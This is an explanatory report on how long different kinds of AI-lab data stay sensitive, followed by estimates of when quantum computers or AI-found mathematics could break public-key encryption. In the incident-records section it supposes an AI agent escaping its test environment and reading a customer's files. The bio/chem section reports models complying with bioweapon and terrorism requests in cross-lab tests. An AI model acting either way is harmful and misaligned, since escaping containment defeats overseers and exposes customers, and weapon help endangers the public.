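A saturated test may still be useful for smaller models. Epoch AI reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year. A question might therefore be useful for 14 months for frontier models and another year for smaller ones, or a little over two years in total. Because tests can turn out easier or harder than expected, one to three years is a reasonable estimate. If the lab plans to reuse a question in a later test, the question stays sensitive until the lab retires that test too.

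Some newer tests have no answer key to keep secret. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on a budget of $300 per problem. The questions are public, so a rival would gain nothing by stealing the benchmark.

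### Biology and chemistry evaluations

Evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon by asking it for that help and recording the answers. If they test a version without safeguards, the transcript may contain the information that safeguards are supposed to withhold.

Weapon instructions in an AI model's transcripts can stay dangerous after the model itself is outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily complied with requests for help with designing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Both companies described the tests as artificial, and a model can answer such a request without giving instructions that work. But if any of the instructions did work, they would still work today, even though both models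 are now far behind the best ones. American law sets no release date for nuclear weapon designs for much the same reason.

The secrecy period therefore depends on when a remedy becomes available. If the transcript describes how to make a disease more dangerous, the remedy might be a vaccine that most people have received. If it describes how to obtain a restricted ingredient, the remedy might be better checks by suppliers, which could take only a few years. Some hazards may never have a remedy. A transcript with usable instructions should therefore stay secret for at least 30 years, with no fixed end date. A transcript with only refusals or textbook facts needs little more protection than an ordinary test. This too is a judgement, and the lab would need specialists to sort the transcripts.

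AI progress could make an old transcript more dangerous. Instructions with several steps missing may be useless to an amateur in 2026, but a model from 2032 might fill in the gaps. The later model might also be able to write the full instructions from scratch, which would make the transcript redundant. But labs and governments are trying to stop widely available models from doing this, so a lab that shortened its secrecy periods because it expected transcripts to become redundant would be counting on those efforts to fail.

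### Software flaws and cryptographic findings

A software vulnerability, however old, stays dangerous until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the company used AI models to search the Firefox browser's code for flaws. The flaws it found included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Attackers could have used either for as long as it remained in the browser.

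After Mozilla ships a fix, it normally keeps the detailed report private for several more months to protect people who are slow to update. This is one of the few secrecy periods with a documented length. If a lab's model finds a flaw in January, the developer ships a fix in March, and nearly everyone has updated by August, the lab's report needs to stay secret for about seven months.

The last part of that period is becoming harder to protect. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can see a change to its code before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned such published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this does not need the original report. The report is most valuable to an attacker before anyone has written a fix, and that time may grow if models find flaws faster than people can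 repair them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, but more than 100 people contributed code to that effort, and few software projects have that many contributors.

A report on a software flaw plausibly stays sensitive for three months to two years if somebody maintains the software, but far longer if the flaw is in equipment that rarely receives updates. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a critic's warning that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. If a hospital keeps a scanner with an unfixable flaw for 15 years, a report on the flaw should stay secret for that long.

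The remedy for an unpublished weakness in cryptography is for everyone to move to a method without it. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found such weaknesses. The companies withheld the methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

Other organisations will take much longer, and even a complete migration would not protect traffic that has already been recorded. If the weakness lets an eavesdropper decrypt those recordings, its details remain harmful until the recorded secrets no longer matter. Ten to 30 years is therefore a cautious estimate of how long the details stay sensitive. That period could end much sooner if someone else publishes the same discovery, which the two companies acknowledge other research labs could make.

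### Records about people and decisions

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment and reads files on a customer's server. The lab's incident report describes the security gap the agent used, which engineers close within days, and the layout of the internal network, which may not change much for five years. It also names the customer and the engineer who had switched off an alarm. A court case could make those names important ten years later, and the engineer may want to keep working for another 30 years. The technical details might need to stay secret for one to five years, and the names for 20 to 40.

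Internal discussions about whether to release a model are valuable to a rival mostly before the release. But what people wrote about each other, or about a risk they decided to accept, can damage careers and be used in lawsuits long afterwards. It seems reasonable to treat these messages as sensitive for 10 to 40 years, depending on how candid they are. Employees may also stop writing down their doubts if they expect others to read them one day.

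A whistleblower needs much the same protection as a police informant. An employee who reports a safety problem at 30 may face retaliation or be refused jobs for another 35 years, and in some countries she could be in physical danger for life. A suitable period of secrecy is 40 to 60 years. Removing her name from the report gives limited protection, because the report often describes a meeting that only a few people attended. If she later speaks publicly, her identity no longer needs protection, but the colleagues who helped her may still need it.

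If officials classify a lab's exchanges with a government under Executive Order 13526, the order's time limits apply and the lab cannot shorten them. Even unclassified messages can reveal which weaknesses worried a government and what it did not know, so it is prudent to treat them as sensitive for 10 to 25 years. Negotiations with a foreign government could stay sensitive for longer, since either side may still be relying on an agreement decades later.

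User conversations probably need the longest protection. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles. A user who is 20 today could easily live another 70 years. American census answers stay confidential for about that long, and most people tell a chatbot far more than they tell the census. The user may also have written about her children, who will probably outlive her. Most conversations are about harmless things like recipes, but no lab can have people read billions of them to find the sensitive ones. It is therefore safest to assume that any large collection that someone could link to its users will stay sensitive for 70 to 90 years. Removing names and account numbers shortens that period only if the remaining text doesn't identify the user.

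### Where fast progress is a good reason for short secrecy

Fast AI progress makes some secrets lose their value sooner. Rivals can train a model as good as the stolen one or find the same method, and better models will make a test obsolete whether or not anyone steals it. But a rival's research won't reveal who complained about a safety problem in 2027. Fast progress therefore justifies a short secrecy period for the commercial value of weights, ordinary training methods and most test questions. It only partly justifies one for software flaws, because AI can speed up repairs but can't make a hospital replace a vulnerable scanner.

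Progress in AI can also make old personal records more dangerous. Today, a thief with ten million stolen conversations would need a lot of time or money to find the few useful for blackmail. By 2040, a cheap model could probably read them all in an afternoon and match many of them to real people. An owner who considers only what a human reader could do with the records will underestimate how long they need to stay secret.

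Even where the argument works, it assumes that progress continues at roughly its recent speed. If progress slowed to the low end of the estimates, the $100 million model would need protection for over six years instead of two or three. Labs also rarely store each class of data separately. A discussion about a training method may include a remark about a colleague's breakdown, and that remark must stay secret for decades.

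In the table, the limits on classified exchanges come from the order, and the few months of secrecy after a software fix follow Mozilla's practice. The other periods are judgements.

| Class of data | Secrecy period | What ends it | Does fast AI progress shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights: commercial value | 1–3 years | Equally good models become free or cheap | Yes |
| Model weights: dangerous abilities | 2–10 years, longer without a defence | Defences improve, or free models can do the same | Partly |
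| Model weights: memorised private data | Up to 70–90 years | The people concerned can no longer be hurt | No |
| Ordinary training methods | 1–3 years | Rivals find or publish them | Yes |
| Rare key methods | 5–10 years | Rivals find or publish them | Partly |
| Held-out evaluation items | 1–3 years | Saturation or retirement of the test | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry transcripts with usable instructions | At least 30 years, no fixed end | A working remedy | No, and it may increase the danger |
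| Flaws in maintained software | 3 months to 2 years | A fix, plus several months for users to update | Partly |
| Flaws in equipment that is rarely updated | 10–20 years | Replacement of the equipment | Hardly |
| Unpublished cryptographic findings | 10–30 years | Migration and the expiry of recorded secrets, or publication by others | Only if others make the same discovery |
| Incident records | 1–5 years for technical details, 20–40 for names | Repairs; the end of careers and legal claims | Only for technical details |
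| Internal deliberation | 10–40 years | The end of careers and legal claims | Only for product plans |
| Whistleblower reports | 40–60 years | Retaliation is no longer possible | No |
| Exchanges with governments | 10–25 years; 10, 25, 50 or 75 if classified | Declassification, or the end of the policy concerned | No |
| User conversations | 70–90 years | The deaths of users and people close to them | No, and it may increase the danger |

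## When computers could break today's public-key encryption

The owner of a record that must stay secret for 40 years needs some idea of how long its encryption will hold. Cryptographers have published estimates of this since the 1970s. The most famous one was far too high because it did not allow for better ways of factoring large numbers.

### The estimate for RSA-129

In August 1977 the inventors of RSA published an encrypted message in *Scientific American* and offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it. Decrypting it required factoring a 129-digit number, later known as RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years.

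The message stayed secret for 17 years. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, has the decrypted message as its title. It describes how about 600 volunteers did most of the computation on more than 1,600 computers in under 220 days. A supercomputer then combined the results in 45 hours, and the team found the two primes on 2 April 1994.

Rivest had imagined a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder in one nanosecond, which was generous, since nobody had such a machine even in 1994. His mistake was in the number of multiplications. He no longer remembers how he arrived at it, but Atkins and colleagues suspect he used Pollard's rho method, which needs about 4√p multiplications to find a prime factor p. For a 63-digit prime, that would take his machine 4 quadrillion years, a tenth of his estimate, so he may also have miscounted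 a zero.

Mathematicians found much faster methods over the next few years. Rivest's imaginary machine could probably have used one of them to factor RSA-129 in two months with the same hardware, 240 quadrillion times faster than he had estimated.

The team used another new method, the quadratic sieve, which looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. To factor 1,649, for example, one can start with the squares of 41 and 43, which leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, the squares of 114 and 80 leave the same remainder. The greatest common divisor of 114 − 80 and 1,649 is 17, which is one of the two prime factors, and the other is 97. For RSA-129, the team collected more than eight million partial results of this kind.

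Forecasts were much more accurate once the method was known and the numbers were only a little larger than those already factored. Researchers used the work needed for a 116-digit number to predict that a 120-digit number would take 950 units of computing, and it took 825. The same formula gave 4,200 units for RSA-129, which took between 4,000 and 6,000. The team also calculated that the 155-digit (512-bit) RSA keys then in common use would take about 92 times as much work as RSA-129. They warned that an organisation with a few million dollars could break one in a few months, but advised against making a firm prediction. According to O'Reilly's *The RSA Challenge*, researchers factored a 155-digit challenge number in August 1999.

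### Projecting the trends forward

Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this kind of forecasting into a method. Arjen Lenstra had worked on RSA-129. The method assumes that attackers gain from faster computers, bigger budgets and better algorithms, and gives each trend its own doubling time. After t years, an attacker's capacity has grown by a factor of

2^(t/c + t/b + t/a)

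where c, b and a are the doubling times, in years, for computing power per dollar, budgets and algorithms. The owner then picks a key long enough that an attack would still cost too much in the last year of the secrecy period.

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, budgets double every ten years, and better algorithms halve the work of factoring every 18 months, an attacker's factoring capacity doubles 1.43 times a year. Starting from the factorisation of RSA-129 in April 1994, capacity would grow 92-fold in about four and a half years, by late 1998. The actual 155-digit factorisation came ten months later. This match is weaker evidence for the assumed rates than it seems, because anyone choosing them today knows how quickly factoring advanced in the 1990s.

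Lenstra and Verheul stated their assumptions, so readers who disagree can change them. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020) offers an online calculator for doing so. But the method works only while progress is fairly smooth. If Rivest had applied the same rates to his own estimate in 1977, he would still have expected the job to take almost two billion years in 1994. A quantum computer would also break the trend, because it would run Shor's algorithm, which is vastly faster at this task.

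### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single atom held by lasers. Good ones make an error about once in a thousand operations. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key (RSA-2048) requires billions of operations with no uncorrected errors, so a quantum computer has to correct its errors as it runs.

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. A quantum computer can't do this because it can't copy an unknown qubit, and reading the qubit would destroy its superposition. Instead, it spreads the information over a group of physical qubits and repeatedly measures whether neighbouring qubits match, which shows where an error occurred without revealing the data. It must catch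 both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change how the weights in a superposition cancel. The group acts as one much more reliable qubit, called a logical qubit.

The usual error-correction scheme, the surface code, needs only a flat grid in which each physical qubit connects to its four neighbours, but it uses hundreds or thousands of physical qubits for each logical one. Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit only if two others are both 1, take up much of the running time. Researchers therefore start by counting the logical qubits and Toffoli gates, then use assumptions about the hardware to estimate how many physical qubits the machine needs and how long it must run.

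### How the estimate for RSA-2048 fell

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that the task would require 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, one error per thousand operations, a round of error checks every microsecond, and control electronics that react within ten microseconds.

Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept all these assumptions and lowered the estimate to under a million qubits. The largest part of the reduction builds on a 2024 discovery by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. Earlier circuits had to hold numbers as long as the key. Their circuit works with remainders after division by many small primes, one prime at a time, and keeps only a small part of the answer. This reduced the logical qubits from about three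 per bit of the key to little more than half a qubit per bit, but raised the number of Toffoli gates from 3 billion to 2 trillion. Gidney cut the gate count more than a hundredfold and stored idle qubits more compactly.

His smaller machine would run for up to a week instead of eight hours. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million, so he mostly traded size for time. This helps someone with old recordings, who can wait a week but needs a machine small enough to build.

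### The estimates of 2026

Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer can break them. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in 18 to 23 minutes. The team, mostly from Google, assumed much the same hardware as Gidney. They studied the curve Bitcoin uses, but the result should also apply to similar curves that protect web traffic. At that speed, one machine running continuously could break 23,000 to 29,000 recorded key exchanges a year.

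They withheld the circuit in case an attacker used it. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm, without seeing the circuit, that it passed 9,000 random tests. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an independent, openly published design needing comparable computing resources followed in June, so the proof is no longer the only evidence for the claim.

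Other teams designed much smaller machines by assuming different hardware. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes the Pinnacle design from the company Iceberg Quantum, which would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. It packs more logical qubits into the same hardware, but each qubit needs connections to ten others, some far away. Babbush and colleagues point out that nobody has demonstrated even seven such connections in a superconducting device, and that Pinnacle lacks a fast way to interpret its error checks. They think a plain grid of half a million qubits would probably be easier to build. Google builds plain grids, so it is not a neutral judge, but these objections are specific enough for others to check.

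The company Oratomic based its estimate on a quantum computer that uses neutral atoms held by lasers. Cloudflare reports that this machine would need only about 10,000 qubits to break P-256, an elliptic curve widely used on the web. It also reports that Oratomic, like Google, deliberately left out crucial details. Breaking RSA-2048 would take 26,000 qubits and about seven months, according to Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*. Basic operations on neutral atoms take 100 to 1,000 times as long as on superconducting circuits.

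The smallest machine yet proposed for breaking RSA-2048 comes from the French company Alice & Bob. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) calculated that 22,593 "cat qubits" could break it in 3.14 days. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit designed to make bit flips extremely rare, leaving mainly phase flips to correct. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips. The company's researchers have measured 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If the time were about an hour, the machine would need some 45,000 qubits, still far fewer than 20 million.

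| Date | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat superconducting grid |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, ten connections per qubit |
| March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Flat superconducting grid |
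| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 26,000 | About 7 months | Neutral atoms |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, almost no bit flips |
| October 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 30,000 | About an hour | Cat qubits, almost no bit flips |

### Which estimates have passed review

Peer-reviewed journals have published the 2019 estimate and Google's elliptic-curve estimate. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists Google's estimate in *PRX Quantum* and still cites Pinnacle as a preprint. ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer* notes that the cat-qubit paper has not been peer reviewed either. Reviewers can check a circuit and its arithmetic, but they cannot confirm that anyone will be able to build the machine. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) has the same limit. It gives computer-checked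 proofs about the attacks but leaves out hardware noise.

Some widely publicised claims have little evidence behind them. In December 2022 a Chinese team suggested that 372 qubits could be enough to break RSA-2048. Specialists, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, rejected this because the method relied on an older factoring technique that nobody had shown to work for large numbers, and the team gave no evidence that the quantum part made it faster. In March 2026 the Advanced Quantum Technologies Institute claimed in a press release, *Cybersecurity Apocalypse in 2026 with a New Algorithm*, that fewer than 5,000 qubits would break both RSA and elliptic curves, and attributed the number to "research extrapolations". Such claims deserve almost no weight until somebody publishes a full circuit for a 2,048-bit key, with its error rate and running time.

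### What exists in late 2026

No existing machine comes close to any of these designs. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the danger to Bitcoin and Ethereum, puts the largest processors at 1,121 qubits (IBM) and 1,180 (Atom Computing). Harvard, MIT and QuEra have demonstrated up to 96 logical qubits, and Quantinuum 48. Engineers at Caltech have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but the array is not a working computer that can break encryption.

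The largest processor would therefore have to grow about 19 times to match the cat-qubit design and over 400 times to match Google's upper limit for elliptic curves. The gap is larger than these ratios suggest, because the qubits must also work together for hours or days. A machine without error correction can run only thousands of operations before errors ruin the result. Jacobs reported in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* (2025) that IBM aimed for 100,000 qubits by 2033 and Quantinuum for a fully error-corrected machine by 2029. Both companies need investors and customers, so their targets may be optimistic.

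Pappalardo and colleagues propose a useful milestone: using a quantum computer to solve a 512-bit Diffie–Hellman problem, which ordinary computers can already solve. This would take about 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes, and would test every part of the attack on RSA-2048. If someone achieves it, data owners should expect the attack on RSA-2048 much sooner.

### What experts expect

Every year since 2019, the Global Risk Institute in Canada and the company evolutionQ have asked experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, surveyed 26 experts, who on average put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* surveyed 32 experts, who put the chance at 19–34% within ten years (Mosca and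 Piani, 2024).

The experts chose from ranges such as "30% to 70%". The 28% average uses the bottom of each range and the 49% average uses the top, so the gap between them does not measure how much the experts disagree, which is far more. In a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Ivezic, 2026), the security consultant Marin Ivezic reports that six experts put the ten-year chance above 70% and seven put it at 5% or less. For 20 years ahead, 92% of the respondents put the chance at 50% or more.

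With only 26 respondents, one expert who changed his answer from 5% to 70% would raise the average by 2.5 points. None of the 26 works in China. The survey also closed before the 2026 estimates appeared, and it did not ask about elliptic curves, which Shaw, an analyst at the research firm GQI, expects to become vulnerable well before RSA-2048. The last two gaps suggest that the averages are too low for today's recorded traffic. But they could be too high, because people who work on quantum computers may be too hopeful about them, and the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ sells protection against them.

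*Quantum Horizon* is more cautious. It gives about a one in six chance by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050.

### Google's 2029 target

In March 2026 Google announced that it would finish moving its systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* gives as reasons progress in hardware and error correction, and lower estimates of the resources needed for factoring. *Google Cloud's 2029 Quantum-Security Roadmap* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Google published a plan for its cloud service in August with the same deadline.

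Google also gave priority to replacing digital signatures. Security Boulevard's *Google Aggressively Targets 2029 to Migrate Fully to PQC* quotes the company as saying that recorded traffic is in danger today, while the threat to signatures is in the future. A forger needs a working quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures, so replacing them quickly makes most sense if such a machine may be close. Cloudflare concludes that Google is worried about one arriving around 2030. This is plausible, but Google may also have started with signatures because much web traffic already uses post-quantum key exchange.

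The target is a deadline for Google's own work, not a forecast. Gidney, who works there, supported phasing out vulnerable systems by 2030 even though he did not expect a large enough machine by then. He preferred "security not to be contingent on progress being slow" (quoted in TechRadar's *Breaking encryption with quantum computers may be easier than we thought*).

### The sceptics

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated. In 2025 he and Stephan Neuhaus published a satirical paper in which they reproduced the quantum factoring records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog trained to bark three times. Their serious complaint was that the record-setting experiments either picked numbers that are unusually easy to factor or used the known answer to simplify the circuit. Gutmann argues that quantum computers have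 factored nothing of interest after three decades of research, while real attackers steal keys and exploit faulty software.

Gidney and others accept that the records are worthless but reject the conclusion. Factoring 21 takes more than a hundred times as many operations between qubits as factoring 15, so a machine without error correction fails almost at once, even if the hardware is improving quickly. Once error correction works on a large scale, machines should soon be able to factor much bigger numbers. On this view, the better measure of progress is how long logical qubits last. Ivezic reports that a logical qubit on Google's Willow chip lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit.

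This reply is convincing about the records, which are very weak evidence either way. But it doesn't settle whether engineers can keep error rates low in a machine with tens of thousands of qubits, and Willow has only 105. Seven of the 26 surveyed experts apparently doubt that anyone will manage it within ten years. Gutmann's remark about real attackers also fits the historical cases of captured messages, but it compares today's dangers, and a recording made today may still exist in 2040.

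### A probability for each year

Counting from 2026, the survey's averages give a 28–49% chance by the end of 2036 and 51–70% by the end of 2041. The latest published averages don't include a five-year figure. In the 2024 survey, the higher average was 14% within five years and 34% within ten, so the five-year chance was about two-fifths of the ten-year chance. Applying the same share now gives 12–20% by the end of 2031. An owner can estimate figures for the years in between by spreading each increase evenly over the years it covers.

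| Years | Chance of first appearing in each year, low to high | Chance that it exists by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 2.4–4.0% | 12–20% |
| 2032–2036 | 3.2–5.8% | 28–49% |
| 2037–2041 | 4.6–4.2% | 51–70% |
| After 2041, or never | No yearly figure | The remaining 30–49% |

In the 2037–2041 row, the high reading gives the smaller yearly chance because more of its probability falls in earlier years. *Quantum Horizon* would give only about 19% by 2036. The survey does not include the new estimates from 2026, so a range of 20–50% by 2036 seems reasonable.

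The owner can then adjust the figures for a particular attacker. Most experts who answered a question about secret programmes thought these could change the timeline by two years or more. If an intelligence agency is two years ahead of the public, its chance of having the machine by 2036 is the table's chance for 2038, or about 37–57%. A criminal group would probably get access years after the first machine appears. The survey's 24-hour limit matters little to an attacker who already has a recording and might accept a smaller machine that takes a month.

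The chance that the machine exists passes 50% in 2037 on the high reading, in 2041 on the low reading and around 2047 in *Quantum Horizon*. An owner who planned for any one of those years would ignore a 12–20% chance that the machine exists by the end of 2031.

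## Whether a mathematical discovery could break it sooner

Recorded traffic may become readable before anyone builds a large quantum computer. A mathematician or an AI model could discover a way to break public-key encryption on ordinary computers. Whoever knew the method could start decrypting old recordings straight away on rented machines.

### Why nobody has proved these methods safe

An attacker with unlimited time could work out an RSA private key from the public key, or a shared secret from two recorded key shares. These methods are secure only if no fast shortcut exists, and nobody has proved that none does.

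A proof of security is hard to find because an attacker can easily check a guess. Anyone can multiply two supposed prime factors and see whether the result matches the public key. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and the class it can also solve quickly P. If the two classes were the same, and the fast solutions were usable in practice, a computer could recover the private key of any public-key method. So a proof that even one such method is secure would also prove that P and NP differ, which has been an open question for 55 years, as Sabin notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026). Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to prove RSA secure, because factoring might still be in P.

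The one-time pad is provably secure, but the two sides must first share a pad as long as everything they will ever send. Confidence in public-key methods rests mainly on decades of failed attacks. Cryptographers can also prove that anyone who broke a particular scheme could solve some well-known problem, such as factoring. Such proofs help them avoid badly designed schemes, but the well-known problem may have a fast solution.

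Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found. He is more confident about symmetric ciphers such as AES. A public-key method needs a problem that is easy to reverse with the private key and hard without it, and only a few neatly structured problems are known to work. AES needs no such structure, so its designers were free to scramble the data messily. A mathematical discovery is therefore more likely to expose a recorded upload than a stolen disk encrypted only with symmetric keys.

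### How SIKE failed

SIKE was a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, based on a proposal from 2011. On 5 July 2022, NIST chose it as one of four candidates for further study. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken it. Their program recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The largest version, which was supposed to be much stronger, took about 21 hours.

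In SIKE, both sides start from the same elliptic curve. Each follows a secret route from curve to curve and publishes the curve it reaches. Finding the route between two such curves still appears hard. But to arrive at a shared secret, each side also has to publish where its route sends certain points on the starting curve. Castryck and Decru used this extra information, together with a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, to test guesses about one small part of the route at a time.

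A combination lock with ten dials shows why this broke SIKE. Someone who has to get all ten digits right at once may need ten billion tries, but if the lock clicks whenever one dial is correct, a hundred are enough. Each extra dial then adds at most ten more tries, which is why the larger versions of SIKE were broken too.

Cryptographers had known about the extra points for eleven years, and the theorem had been in print for 25 years. The best public attack remained far from practical until the day a better one replaced it. Someone projecting the trend forward, as researchers did successfully with RSA-129, would not have foreseen the break.

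The damage was small because SIKE had not become a standard. Google and Cloudflare tried it in some real browser connections in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic curve in a hybrid key exchange, so anyone who recorded those connections still has to break the elliptic-curve part.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found in July 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found by its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, one on the signature scheme HAWK and one on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

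HAWK was a candidate for a future post-quantum standard. The new attack roughly halves its bits of security, so a key expected to take 2²⁰⁰ steps to break would take about 2¹⁰⁰. The designers could make up for this by doubling the key sizes, but that would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. As with SIKE, the tools for the attack already existed, and the model combined them more thoroughly than anyone had before.

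Other researchers can easily check this result by running Anthropic's program and testing whether the key it recovers produces valid signatures. The program takes a few hours to recover the key of a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had published as a challenge.

The AES result is much harder to check and matters less. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. The model modestly improved a 2013 attack on seven rounds. The new attack needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it, and experts must verify its speed on paper or with computer-checked proofs. The attacker must also persuade the owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing with the same secret key. At 16 bytes each, those blocks equal about 74 billion years of global internet traffic. Someone who has only a recording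 or a stolen disk cannot make this request.

The people involved seem to have done little of the mathematics. Green concluded from Anthropic's published prompts that staff had simply told the model to find new results and kept it working until it did. He suggested a budget of about $100,000, which is small compared with the cost of employing a team of specialists for years. But people still had to decide which results were real, and Green warns that models produce many attacks that look convincing but are wrong.

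CryptanalysisBench, also from July, uses 191 tasks to measure how well AI models attack cryptography. The scores on any such test depend on what counts as a break. Cryptographers usually count any method that beats trying every key, even one as impractical as the attack on seven-round AES, while a data owner cares about attacks that somebody can carry out. A model may also reproduce a published attack from its training data instead of working one out. The HAWK result is better evidence of ability on this point, because no attack of that strength had been published.

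### The lattice papers of November

By late November, people were speculating that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet. The rumours grew when an Anthropic engineer posted a link to a new review panel's website. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures.

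The underlying problem is to solve equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. Multiplying 3 by 2 and 5 by 7 and adding the results gives 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. The owner adds an error of 1 and publishes the multipliers 2 and 7 with the answer 8. Without the errors, an attacker could collect a few such equations and solve them with school algebra. Combining the equations makes the errors grow, and with hundreds of secret numbers they become large enough to hide the answer. In geometric terms, the exact answers form a point on a grid with hundreds of dimensions, called a lattice, and the attacker sees only a point near it.

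ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by building their tables of multipliers from short lists that they reuse in a regular pattern. Cryptographers call the resulting lattices structured. Anthropic's most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern and is much faster than any earlier method for very large structured lattices.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this does not threaten the standards at present. The attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the length of the lists. The running time of earlier attacks grows exponentially with n, so they are far slower once n is large enough. If an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes n^(16 log₂ n), then at n = 256 the old attack needs 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2¹⁰²⁴. The new attack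 is faster only when n is in the thousands. At n = 8,192, it needs 2²⁷⁰⁴ steps and the old one 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

These two formulas are invented, but the real standards are also on the side of the crossover where the new attack is slower than earlier ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by using more lists. The group estimated that attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Earlier attacks need much less computation, but even they are impractical.

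The group has 21 members, and Anthropic showed several of them the results two weeks before publication. Because the papers are public, other cryptographers can check the group's conclusion. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that Cloudflare's researchers also found that the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists.

The longer-term outlook is less certain. Anthropic tried to extend the attack to deployed systems and failed, but called the attack "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future", as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The other three papers made the company more confident in unstructured lattices, which lack the regular pattern but are less efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects researchers to improve the attack soon but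 does not know whether the improvements will help at practical sizes.

The group also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. They rely on work by OpenAI that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems always take exponential time. The group does not estimate how much computation these attacks would need at the key sizes used in practice, but the disproof shows that AI can overturn an assumption that many researchers had relied on for years.

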